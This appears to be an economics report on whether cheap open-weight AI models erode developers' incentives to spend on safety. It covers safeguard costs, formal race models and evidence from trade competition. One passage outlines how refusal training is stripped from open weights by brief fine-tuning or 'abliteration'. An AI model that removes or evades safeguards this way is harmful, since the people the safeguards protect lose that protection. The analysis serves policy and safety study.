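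The best-graded developers also leave gaps in their testing. The Future of Life Institute found no company that had an independent party check its safety evaluations, and none that ran a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model makes people better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI's outside testers finished evaluating GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff were using it widely.

### Why open weights matter even for a well-tested model

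A model released as downloadable weights keeps only one of a hosted model's protections, its training to refuse certain requests. Filters, monitoring and the option of withdrawing the model all depend on the developer running the service.

Even the refusals are easy to remove. Users can retrain a model briefly on examples in which it complies, or use a technique called abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and deletes it from the weights. CAISI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2. Jailbreak tests on an open model measure how well it resists people who don't alter it.

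If someone discovers a new jailbreak in a hosted model, its developer can update the filters that afternoon. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that developers permanently lose the ability to make such fixes when they publish a model's weights. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025. Defenders now have four to seven months to repair their systems before a similar ability becomes available without the same safeguards.

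Z.ai took several safety precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. It launched the model in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also added safeguards against malicious requests and limited the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. American developers use much the same measures. But Z.ai admitted, according to Axios, that it would not be able to control how people modify the model once the weights were public.

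A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore needs a different kind of test, one that assumes the safeguards will be removed. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that even these copies fell short of OpenAI's existing closed model o3, and the company released the weights. Such a test costs more than a set of trick questions, and it is useful only if the developer is prepared to keep the weights private when the model fails.

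Openness also has safety benefits. Researchers can examine an open model directly, and UK AISI says it does some of its safety research this way. A company that runs a model on its own machines also keeps its data from the developer. Every open-weight model, including Amazon's and Nvidia's, has these benefits and lacks the same safeguards.

### What safety work costs

If careful developers charge more because they are careful, safety costs should be large enough to explain a good part of the price gap. Research staff and pre-release tests are fixed costs, which stay the same however much the model is used. The cost of filters and monitoring rises with each query. Delaying a release also costs the developer sales.

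Developers disclose little about their safety staff. When the Future of Life Institute asked how many people worked mainly on technical safety, OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving numbers. Z.ai reported a Safety Center with "10+" technical employees, who work on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks.

Even on generous assumptions, safety staff would take up a small share of a large developer's revenue. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 people working on safety, each costing $1 million a year including the computers they use. Anthropic's third-quarter sales amount to $68 billion at an annual rate, so dismissing all of them would save $1 billion a year, or about 1.5% of revenue, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 75% less per token than Anthropic's best model. Safety staff can take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Twenty of them at $250,000 each would have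 used nearly 5% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million.

Running tests is cheap compared with designing them. UK AISI spent about $85 on each 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or about $850 for the usual ten attempts. Expert time costs more. Anthropic brought in nine biologists and two chemists to probe Opus 4.7, and OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers with those of groups of 12 and 19 people with doctorates. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $35,000, and OpenAI up to $25,000, for finding a jailbreak that works on all of the company's test questions. None of these sums would noticeably change the price of a token.

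Estimates of the cost of regulation mostly concern smaller systems. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The estimate doesn't apply to a general-purpose model whose developer spreads the cost over billions of queries.

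Filters are the per-use cost with the best published measurements. Anthropic's version, called constitutional classifiers, uses smaller models to check conversations for requests such as how to make a chemical weapon. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In tests published in January 2025, the filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, Anthropic reported a new design that first screens every exchange with a check that needs very little computing, then sends only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. The extra computing fell to about 1%, and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05%.

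The British network test gives a sense of how much of a price gap filters could explain. The run that cost $85 with Opus 4.6 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Anthropic's price covered only computing, and the filters added 23.7% to it, removing them would lower the price by about $16, to $69. If the filters added only the newer figure of 1%, removing them would save less than a dollar. The true savings would be smaller, since the price actually also includes profit and research costs.

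Delaying a release could cost more than staff and filters together. OpenAI and Google told the Future of Life Institute that their outside testers had two to three weeks with a model before release. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10% from their third-quarter rate, each week of delay would put off about $130 million of revenue, or about $390 million over three weeks. The real loss is smaller because some of that money arrives later and much of the testing happens while engineers are still preparing the launch. Z.ai reduced the cost of waiting by withholding the weights of GLM-5.3 while selling access to the model, which made it the only supplier for two weeks.

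But a delay does not raise the cost of producing each token, so it does little to explain why one model costs a quarter as much as another on the same day.

### Other reasons for the price gap

Much of the price gap disappears among models of similar ability. In September 2025, when DeepSeek's models did so badly on safeguards, they weren't cheaper to use. NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026 DeepSeek had a small price advantage. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on seven tests. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

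The cost gap is much larger against a premium model. On tasks that both models could always solve, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The graders rated the developers of GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.5 well above DeepSeek on safety, so a difference in care can't explain why GPT-5.4 mini cost close to what DeepSeek's model did while Opus 4.5 cost 45 times as much. Anthropic was charging for a model that had been near the best available, and customers had been willing to pay.

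Efficient design explains part of what remains. Gartner, a consultancy, reports that on long inputs DeepSeek V4 needs 27% of the computing and 10% of the memory its predecessor used. This matters most for agents, which reread their whole history at every step. In May, DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million tokens for text the model had already processed, against $0.075 for GPT-5.4 mini, even though DeepSeek's price for new input was more than twice as high. At DeepSeek's rate, 100 million tokens of old text would cost $1.45, which is why the British test run could be so cheap. SemiAnalysis (2026), from a firm that studies AI hardware, describes a method in Z.ai's GLM models that makes long inputs cheaper to process, and reports that Z.ai more than doubled the speed of one stage of GLM-5.3's training. American developers use such techniques too, and OpenAI credited engineering for its own price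 cuts, so efficiency better explains why prices are falling everywhere than why Chinese prices are lower.

Open weights lower prices by letting hosts compete. Any company with suitable computers can sell access to GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4, and customers can easily move between hosts because the model is the same. Hosts that didn't train the model have no training costs to recover, so competition pushes their prices towards the cost of electricity and machines. Anthropic, which decides who may sell access to Claude, can charge enough to pay for the next model. The developer of an open model has to fund its next model from its own hosted service, other businesses or investors.

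According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth about $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and $65 billion by mid-July. A company worth over 600 times its previous year's revenue can afford to sell cheaply for a while. Chinese state funds and subsidised computing, which the House committee blamed for low prices, also let developers charge less than their full costs. Without the companies' accounts, an outsider can't say how much of the discount comes from the state and how much from shareholders who expect growth.

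Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may also save money, because the second developer gets some of the first model's ability without repeating the research behind it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why K3 does much worse at hacking than its general scores would predict. A model trained on a closed American model's answers can't easily learn what that model refuses to show. If K3 was made this way, American spending on refusals limited what a foreign rival could copy, and buyers of Claude or GPT don't pay for that benefit.

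These causes overlap too much for anyone to say exactly how much each contributes. For example, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and failed experiments. Whether V3 was cheap to make depends on how much of that spending is counted, and on how much DeepSeek learned from other companies' published work.

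Publishing a model's weights contributes to both low prices and weak safeguards. It lets rival hosts drive the price down, and it lets users run the model without filters or monitoring. Buyers will therefore often find that the cheaper product is less protected, even if its developer saved almost nothing by neglecting safety. A closed developer that dropped its filters to compete would save around 1% of its computing costs and would still have to charge enough to pay for its research.

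## How lost sales change the return on safety work

Cheap rivals can weaken a developer's reasons to spend on safety, even though cutting safety work would do little to lower its price. A developer profits from safety work when customers choose its model because they trust it, and when it spends less on accidents. That profit depends on how much the developer sells and what it earns on each sale, and cheap rivals can reduce both.

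### A model of one developer

Suppose a developer sells Q million units of AI use a year and earns a margin of m dollars on each, after paying for the computing. Accidents cost it ℓ dollars per unit, in refunds, lawsuits and repairs. It spends s million dollars a year on safety. That spending wins it θ√s million extra units from customers who prefer a safer model, and cuts the accident cost by λ√s dollars per unit. In millions of dollars,

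profit = m(Q + θ√s) − Q(ℓ − λ√s) − s

The square roots give safety work diminishing returns, so the developer must spend four times as much to double the effect. The model leaves out accidents on the extra units to keep the algebra short.

An extra dollar of safety spending raises √s by 1/(2√s). It therefore earns mθ/(2√s) dollars on new sales and saves Qλ/(2√s) dollars on accidents. The developer gains as long as these add up to more than the dollar it spent, so it should stop when

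(mθ + Qλ) / (2√s) = 1

Solving for s gives the most profitable level of spending:

s* = ((mθ + Qλ) / 2)²

The basic accident cost ℓ has dropped out. Accidents that safety work cannot prevent will lower the developer's profit, but they don't change how much it should spend on safety unless they drive it out of business.

The table applies the formula to hypothetical numbers. In every row λ is 0.02, so the first million dollars of safety work saves two cents per unit.

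| Case | Q | m | θ | mθ | Qλ | s* ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap rivals | 100 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Only sales fall | 70 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.89 |
| Only the margin falls | 100 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.24 |
| Sales and margin fall | 70 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.25 |
| Both fall, and buyers come to choose on trust | 70 | 0.40 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 5.29 |
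| Market doubles, then both fall | 140 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.84 |
| Market doubles, no cheap rivals | 200 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.00 |

When cheap rivals cut a developer's sales by 30% and its margin by a fifth, its safety spending falls from $4 million to $2.25 million. Part of the fall is a scale effect. The developer tests a model once to protect every unit it sells, so the test is worth less when it sells fewer units. The rest is a margin effect, because each sale won through a reputation for safety now earns 40 cents instead of 50.

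A differentiation effect can outweigh both. Suppose a few well-publicised failures of cheap models lead buyers to favour developers they trust, so that the same safety work wins twice as many customers. The developer then spends $5.29 million on safety, more than before the rivals arrived. A rise in θ from 4 to 6.5 would keep spending at $4 million.

Market growth can hide the damage to safety spending. If the market doubles before the rivals take their share, the developer spends $4.84 million, which looks like progress, but without the rivals it would have spent $9 million. The argument about cheap models concerns the difference, and company accounts can show only the $4.84 million. The growing market is probably the more realistic case for a leading developer, given how fast Anthropic's sales have grown.

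Measuring safety spending as a share of gross profit can also hide a cut. In the example, the developer spends about 7.4% of gross profit on safety both before the rivals arrive and after they have reduced its sales and margin, even though its safety spending falls by 44%. A company could truthfully report that it had kept safety spending at a constant share of gross profit.

The results assume that θ stays the same when sales fall. If a developer that loses 30% of its customers also attracts 30% fewer customers by being safe, θ falls to 2.8 and safety spending falls to $1.59 million.

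### Work done once and work done on every query

The scale effect applies to safety work that a developer does once per model, such as red-teaming or alignment research, but not to filters. Suppose spending k dollars per unit on filtering cuts the accident cost of each unit by 0.2√k dollars. By the same reasoning as before, the developer should spend (0.2/2)² dollars, or one cent, per unit, however many units it sells. If sales fall from 100 million units to 70 million, filtering spending falls from $1 million to $700,000, but each unit keeps the same protection.

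Traditional law and economics similarly found that, for ordinary products, a firm's care does not depend on the structure of its market. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) surveys models of imperfect competition, where that conclusion can fail. In one of their earlier models, firms choose how safe to make their products based partly on how easily buyers can replace one firm's product with another's, even when the firms are liable for every accident.

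Lost sales therefore threaten testing and research more than they threaten filters. A fall in total safety spending can also make the harm look larger than it is, since part of the fall may come from having fewer queries to filter.

### What customers can see

Customers can reward safety only if they recognise it. They can read published test results, but few can judge whether a developer looked hard enough for dangerous abilities. If they cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, θ is zero, and the developer in the example spends $1 million on safety instead of $4 million, even before a rival appears. Losing 30% of its sales then reduces its safety spending to $490,000. Cutting its price without losing sales would not change that spending, because safety work saves the developer the same accident costs whatever it charges.

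Safeguards can also drive customers away, as when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after a closed American one refused its request. For a developer that loses more customers this way than it gains by being safe, θ is negative. Thinner margins would then make it slightly more willing to be careful, because it loses less profit on each customer its safeguards drive away.

The hopeful case in the table, where buyers come to choose on trust, assumes that cheap rivals make a careful developer stand out. Chen and Hua (2017) give a reason to doubt this in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*. In their model, firms invest in safety partly to protect their reputations, but a firm gains less from its reputation when competing products become more alike. A firm with close substitutes earns a thin margin, so it loses less when an accident drives its customers away. If cheap models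 catch up with expensive ones on most tasks, AI developers could also have less to lose from an accident.

The studies of OpenRouter's customers measured how customers responded to a model's price and ability, so the size of θ is still unknown. Some large companies have compliance departments that ask about testing, but a programmer who switches models by editing one line of code probably asks less.

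### Who pays for accidents

In the formula, λ counts only the accident costs that the developer pays. If every dollar of harm it pays for came with another dollar of harm to strangers, and courts made it pay for both, λ would double to 0.04. The developer would then spend $9 million before cheap rivals arrived and $4.84 million afterwards. Competition would still cut spending by nearly half, but the developer would spend more than the $4 million it chose when it had neither rivals nor liability to strangers.

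According to Tsoy, liability gives a developer a reason to invest in safety when extra training can reduce accident costs. When training can't reduce them, liability makes AI less profitable to sell, so companies sell less of it and have less reason to make it safer. Tsoy also finds that a law moving an existing liability from the companies using a model to its developer changes neither safety spending nor anyone's profit, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost.

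Developers can also use contracts to settle who pays for accidents. Hua and Spier (2019), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, model a firm whose customers differ in how often they have accidents. If the accident-prone customers benefit least from the product, they are the most likely to leave, so the firm accepts liability to keep them and invests efficiently in safety. If they benefit most, they will buy anyway, so the firm disclaims liability and spends too little on safety. A company that lets AI agents work unsupervised probably gains more than a casual user and also has more accidents. If that is typical, developers have a commercial reason to disclaim liability, and Hua and Spier conclude that the law must then intervene.

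Even under strict liability, a company cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. A developer worth $10 billion might have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A measure that halved the risk would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year, but would save the developer only $50 million a year, because it can lose no more than $10 billion. If cheap rivals reduced its value to $7 billion, the saving would fall to $35 million, and the developer would have less reason to adopt the measure.

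Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces discipline firms fairly well when they harm their own customers but poorly when they harm outsiders. Market incentives to fund safety research are also weak because the research costs a great deal upfront, its results help competitors who paid nothing for it, and a disaster at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout wants governments to require developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout works for an AI insurance company that would gain business from this, but the economic reasoning doesn't depend on Trout's employment.

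For the largest risks, no plausible amount of sales would pay for enough safety work. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value people place on their lives, which implies that someone would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annual rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. Even a developer with no foreign competitors would spend far less.

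### Scarce money and chips

The formula assumes a developer funds any safety work that returns more than it costs. A developer short of money has to compare safety with its other spending options. If research on more capable models returns $1.50 for every dollar, the developer should stop spending on safety once the last dollar returns less than $1.50. In the example, this lowers safety spending from $4 million to $1.78 million. If rivals also take the same share of its sales and margin as before, spending falls to $1 million.

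Chips can be scarce as well. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that developers use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. Losing sales therefore reduces revenue but frees up chips. A developer could use the spare capacity to run safety tests it had been postponing, or to train its next model sooner, which a developer worried about losing customers has a strong reason to do.

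Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of developers. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that with few developers, extra resources can make AI safer because each developer can spend more on both safety and speed. Above a critical number of developers, extra resources have the opposite effect.

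This result also applies when developers lose resources. If cheap foreign models took revenue from a handful of leading American companies, the model predicts more danger. In a crowded industry, the same loss would make AI safer by slowing everyone down, which is close to Lambert's reason for welcoming strong open models. Under this model, the number of developers really in the race matters more than how much money they are losing.

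### When developers compete on price

Most formal papers on AI competition are about speed. Tsoy's October 2026 paper is the one discussed here that deals with what customers pay. It models a developer that invests in safety and then bargains over fees with several companies that build products on its AI. Those companies can do further safety training before they compete for consumers.

The companies using the model spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because part of what one gains is another's loss. A safer travel chatbot, for example, wins customers from other travel agencies. But with more competitors, each company sells less and so has less to gain from safety. If their products are moderately similar and accidents fall in proportion to the training data, Tsoy's formula implies that going from two companies to five lowers each company's target level of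 safety by about 17%. The developer's incentive to invest in safety grows with the number of companies, because one round of training benefits them all, but bargaining over fees can still lead the developer to invest too little.

An appendix on rival developers and open-weight models contradicts the third link in the argument about cheap models. Cheap alternatives reduce the fees the developer can charge but do not change how much it invests in safety.

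Suppose a bank values a developer's model at $100 million a year and the two split the gain equally, so the bank pays $50 million. Safety work that prevents $10 million of accidents raises the value to $110 million and the fee to $55 million. Now a free model appears that would be worth $60 million to the bank. The bank now gains only $40 million by choosing the developer's model, so the fee drops to $20 million. Safety work still adds $10 million to that gain and $5 million to the fee, so the developer earns $30 million less but gets the same return on safety work.

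Tsoy's developer profits from safety work by charging existing customers more for a safer AI model, whereas the developer in the small model profits partly by attracting new customers. Falling margins weaken only the incentive that comes from new customers. Real developers probably have some of both incentives, with large contracts closer to Tsoy's case and sales at a fixed list price closer to the small model.

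Tsoy's result has several limits. If fees fall too far, the developer leaves the market and its safety work stops. Tsoy also has to assume that switching is difficult, because otherwise developers would undercut one another until none made a profit. Companies mainly use the cheap model as a threat in bargaining. If a company moves to an open-weight model, it gets only the safety training it does for itself, and total safety is generally lower. Investment tends to grow with the size of the market, as in the small model, so a developer that loses many customers outright would have less reason to invest. Tsoy's analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks.

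### When developers compete on speed

In the remaining formal papers, developers race to be first and do not set prices. A cheap foreign model matters in these races only if its developer could win, shorten the leader's lead, or drain the leader's resources. DeepSeek can take an American company's translation business without doing any of these things.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of these models. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much each team dislikes losing to another.

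Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which is worth se times that amount. Against this, it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway and suffering the extra risk, which costs ε/n. When the gain and the cost balance,

s = μ / (en)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and face an 80% chance. Knowledge makes things worse, since two teams that each know their own capability face a 67% chance.

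In this model, when every team can see every other team's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e. The leader therefore takes less care as its lead shrinks, even if the team behind never overtakes it. In UK AISI's tests, open-weight models are closing the gap with closed ones at hacking. Under the model's assumptions, that would give the leaders a reason to take fewer precautions, whatever the open models cost.

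Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above the critical number of developers, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. A catastrophe would hurt a developer that dropped out as much as one that stayed in, so each prefers to stay and hope to win.

Gan analyzes a race between three labs numerically. Each lab chooses what share of its chips to use for making its models more capable, a fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest serve customers. A faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three, but each lab counts only a third of the risk that its own research adds.

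Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Under this assumption, the three labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint profit would lengthen that period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. These figures are illustrative, and the gap between racing and cooperating depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed.

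In Gan's calculations, labs use 11% of their chips for capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four, which is the most that the fixed safety share allows. These figures assume that adding a lab does not itself add danger. If each lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

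Labs would partly offset the benefit of a safety requirement by moving chips from customers to capability research. If every lab had to spend 25% of its chips on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Restraint by one lab achieves about 27% as much as the same restraint required of all three.

Gan also finds that open source could end the race. If every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Releasing a model's weights does much less to slow the race, because a developer can publish a finished model while keeping its next one private. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

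*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither controls. If the more capable model gets too far ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Neither firm spends money on safety, but pausing to let safety knowledge catch up delays a firm's development. The firms race when the danger is low, can restrain each other without government intervention when it is high, and may do either in between. Cooperation becomes harder when firms can hide their most capable models, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices.

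Experiments on such races are at an early stage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in a short, simplified race affected the player's willingness to take risks. The finding came from unplanned, exploratory analysis, and only the player faced the danger in the experiment.

Price competition could still affect a race for speed by changing how much developers value the future. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are more likely to hold back when they put more weight on later profits. A developer that expects cheap rivals to take most of its customers within a few years has less future profit to protect by waiting, so it may race harder even if those rivals never come close to the lead.

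## What import competition did to firms' spending on pollution control, worker safety and research

In theory, a careful firm may respond to cheap rivals by spending less on safety, more, or the same. Economists have tested this on manufacturers, which have faced many surges of imports. They look for a change in competition that the firms did not cause, such as a trade agreement that cut tariffs (taxes on imports) on some products more than on others, and compare the firms that lost protection with similar firms that kept it. Comparing firms that face many imports with firms that face few would not isolate the effect of competition, because foreign goods often enter industries where domestic firms were already weak, and weak firms may neglect safety anyway.

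### Less spending and less pollution in Mexico

Mexico cut many of its tariffs between 2000 and 2003, mostly under free trade agreements with its North American neighbours and the European Union. Gutiérrez and Teshima (2018), in *Abatement expenditures, technology choice, and environmental performance*, used these cuts to study pollution control at Mexican plants. They compared plants in the same industry whose products had different tariff cuts, using government surveys and satellite measurements of particles in the air nearby. Import competition led the plants to spend less on environmental protection, but they also used energy more efficiently and polluted less.

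Gutiérrez and Teshima's earlier working paper, *Import Competition and Environmental Performance* (2010), gives the size of these effects. For each percentage-point cut in the tariff, plants spent 5% to 6% less on environmental protection and energy saving. Their fuel and electricity bills, which averaged 2% of sales, fell by about 0.05% of sales. The average tariff fell from 7.7% to 4.1%. If the effects are proportional to the tariff cut, the average plant cut its environmental and energy investment by about a fifth and its energy bills by about 9%.

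Gutiérrez and Teshima think the plants cut both their pollution and their spending on pollution control by changing how they made things. Teshima had already found that the same plants responded to the tariff cuts by doing more research, including on production processes. A plant with newer equipment burns less fuel per unit, so it can meet its emission limits with less spending on pollution control. They point out that anyone who saw only the spending figures would have concluded that imports were bad for the environment.

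An AI developer's safety budget could mislead in the same way. Anthropic's redesigned filters need far less computing than the old ones, so someone who saw only the budget would think the company had cut safety spending.

The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that environmental spending fell. Each percentage-point cut in the tariff was associated with about 0.4% less particle pollution, but the result was no longer statistically significant once Gutiérrez and Teshima allowed for different changes in each Mexican state. The spending result has a weakness too, because only 4% of plants reported any environmental investment. Gutiérrez and Teshima also considered whether managers had treated this investment as a luxury and dropped it when competition became tougher. If so, managers would probably have cut spending on workers' health too, but Gutiérrez and Teshima found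 no such cut.

These tariff cuts mainly exposed Mexican plants to American and European goods. Cheaper Chinese goods seem to have done more damage. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Import Competition on Mexican Manufacturing Plants* (2019) reports that Chinese imports reduced employment, sales and productivity at Mexican plants between 2003 and 2013. Small, inefficient plants were hurt most, and the most efficient ones were barely affected. A plant that is becoming less productive is probably not installing cleaner equipment, so the fall in pollution may not be a good guide to the effects of very cheap competition.

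### More injuries in small American factories

McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, studied injuries in American factories as Chinese imports grew between 1996 and 2007. They estimate that the imports raised the risk of injury by 13% at the smallest factories, which was as bad for workers as a pay cut of 1% to 2%.

McManus and Schaur's 2014 working paper used records from the federal workplace safety regulator covering about 172,000 factories and just over half of manufacturing employment. A boom in demand for furniture, for example, could increase imports of Chinese furniture and also cause more accidents among American furniture workers by rushing them. To separate this effect from that of Chinese competition, McManus and Schaur relied on the part of China's export growth that also appeared in eight other rich countries, which is more likely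 to reflect changes in China.

Chinese imports in an industry grew by 128% over a typical five-year period. That growth raised injury rates by about 13% at the smallest tenth of factories and 10% at the median factory, compared with what they would otherwise have been. The effect was not statistically significant at factories with more than about 250 workers.

McManus and Schaur also studied a change in trade policy. Until 2001, Congress voted every year on whether to keep low tariffs on Chinese goods, and then the United States made the low tariffs permanent. The rates stayed the same, but Chinese companies no longer had to fear a sudden increase, so more of them found exporting to America worth the cost. Injuries grew faster after 2001 in industries where the threatened increase had been larger. For an average industry, the effect over five years was about 6% at the smallest factories and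 too small to detect at the median factory.

Their explanation is that managers divide limited time between getting more work out of people and keeping them safe. Many of the costs of an injury come later, as higher insurance premiums or a worse reputation, and a factory that closes avoids them. Suppose an injury today will cost a factory $100,000 in two years. A factory with a 5% chance of closing each year should expect to pay about $90,000, and one with a 30% chance about $49,000. Imports make closure more likely, so a factory has less reason to work on safety even before it has lost many sales. An AI developer that doubts it will exist in three years has the same reason to put off safety work.

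In this theory, output per worker rises as safety gets worse. Greater efficiency made Mexican plants cleaner because they wasted less fuel, but American factories may have become more productive partly by pushing their workers harder. Whether efficiency reduces harm therefore depends on how a firm achieves it.

McManus and Schaur attribute 62,000 to 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year, about 7% of all cases in manufacturing, to the growth in Chinese imports. American injury rates were falling throughout the period, so a factory could have reported fewer injuries every year even while imports were making it more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

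The estimate could be too high or too low. Factories report their own injuries, and workers who fear for their jobs may hide them, though workers in a factory that is about to close may have less reason to. The comparisons also leave out factories that closed during the period, whose managers had the strongest reason to neglect safety. In a later study of American manufacturing, Lai, Lu and Ng (2022) write that other research generally finds that import competition harms health.

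### Large companies that took on more responsibility

Large American companies responded differently to tariff cuts in the 1990s. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied 34 cases in which the tariff on an industry's products fell sharply, on average from 2.6% to 1.3%. Although these tariffs were small, affected companies were 38% more likely to mention stronger competition in their annual reports after the cuts, compared with 7% for similar companies in other industries.

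Flammer matched 254 companies affected by tariff cuts with 254 others of similar size, profitability and cash holdings. Flammer measured responsibility using ratings from KLD, a firm that rated companies for investors by counting their good practices in areas such as employee relations, product quality and the environment. The average company had 1.75 good practices before the cuts. Over the next three years, affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 more than the comparison group, an increase of 18% to 23%.

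Most of the increase went to people who could do something for the company in return:

| Who benefited | Extra good practices per company |
|---|---|
| Employees | 0.173 |
| Customers | 0.134 |
| Environment | 0.057 |
| Society at large | 0.001 |

Employees and customers account for about 84% of the total. Companies that sold to consumers responded about twice as strongly as those that sold to other businesses. Flammer argues that domestic companies struggled to match foreign costs and competed instead through their better relationships with local people, which is the differentiation effect. Flammer acknowledges that consumer companies may also have responded more strongly because foreign rivals had a larger cost advantage in consumer goods.

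KLD's ratings count practices, so they don't show how much a company spent or whether anyone was better off. KLD also listed bad practices, but Flammer left them out because other researchers had found that combining good and bad practices gave an unreliable measure. A company could therefore have scored higher for its childcare while its factories became more dangerous.

Two studies of competition in general, rather than imports specifically, reached different results. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* used data from 48 countries between 2002 and 2015 and found that companies took on more social responsibility when competition intensified, especially where social norms valued it. *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*, a study of Chinese companies, found that more competition was associated with worse environmental performance, and concluded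 that companies mostly could not escape competition by being greener.

### Research in the United States and Europe

Research is a closer match for the safety work that AI developers do once per model, because a company pays for both before it knows how much it will sell.

In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues linked American patents to the companies that owned them and measured what happened as Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007. For each percentage point of the market that Chinese imports gained, affected companies' global sales fell by about 0.8%, their research spending by 0.95% and their patents by about 1.4%, relative to other companies. Research spending fell roughly in line with sales, much as the scale effect predicts.

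The negative effect of Chinese imports on patenting appeared only once Autor and colleagues allowed for earlier trends in patenting. Computer makers, for example, faced a surge of Chinese imports and also produced far more patents, but their patenting had taken off before the imports arrived. Patents owned by universities and governments did not fall in the technologies most exposed to imports, which suggests that companies lacked money or incentive rather than ideas.

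*Trade Induced Technical Change?*, by Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, reached the opposite conclusion about Europe. It used the removal of quotas on particular Chinese goods, after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, to study companies in 12 countries between 1996 and 2007. The companies most exposed to Chinese imports produced more patents, even though imports also reduced jobs, profits and prices. The paper explains this with "trapped factors", workers and equipment that a company can't easily move elsewhere. When imports ruin the market for an old product, it costs the company less to put those workers and equipment to work on a new one.

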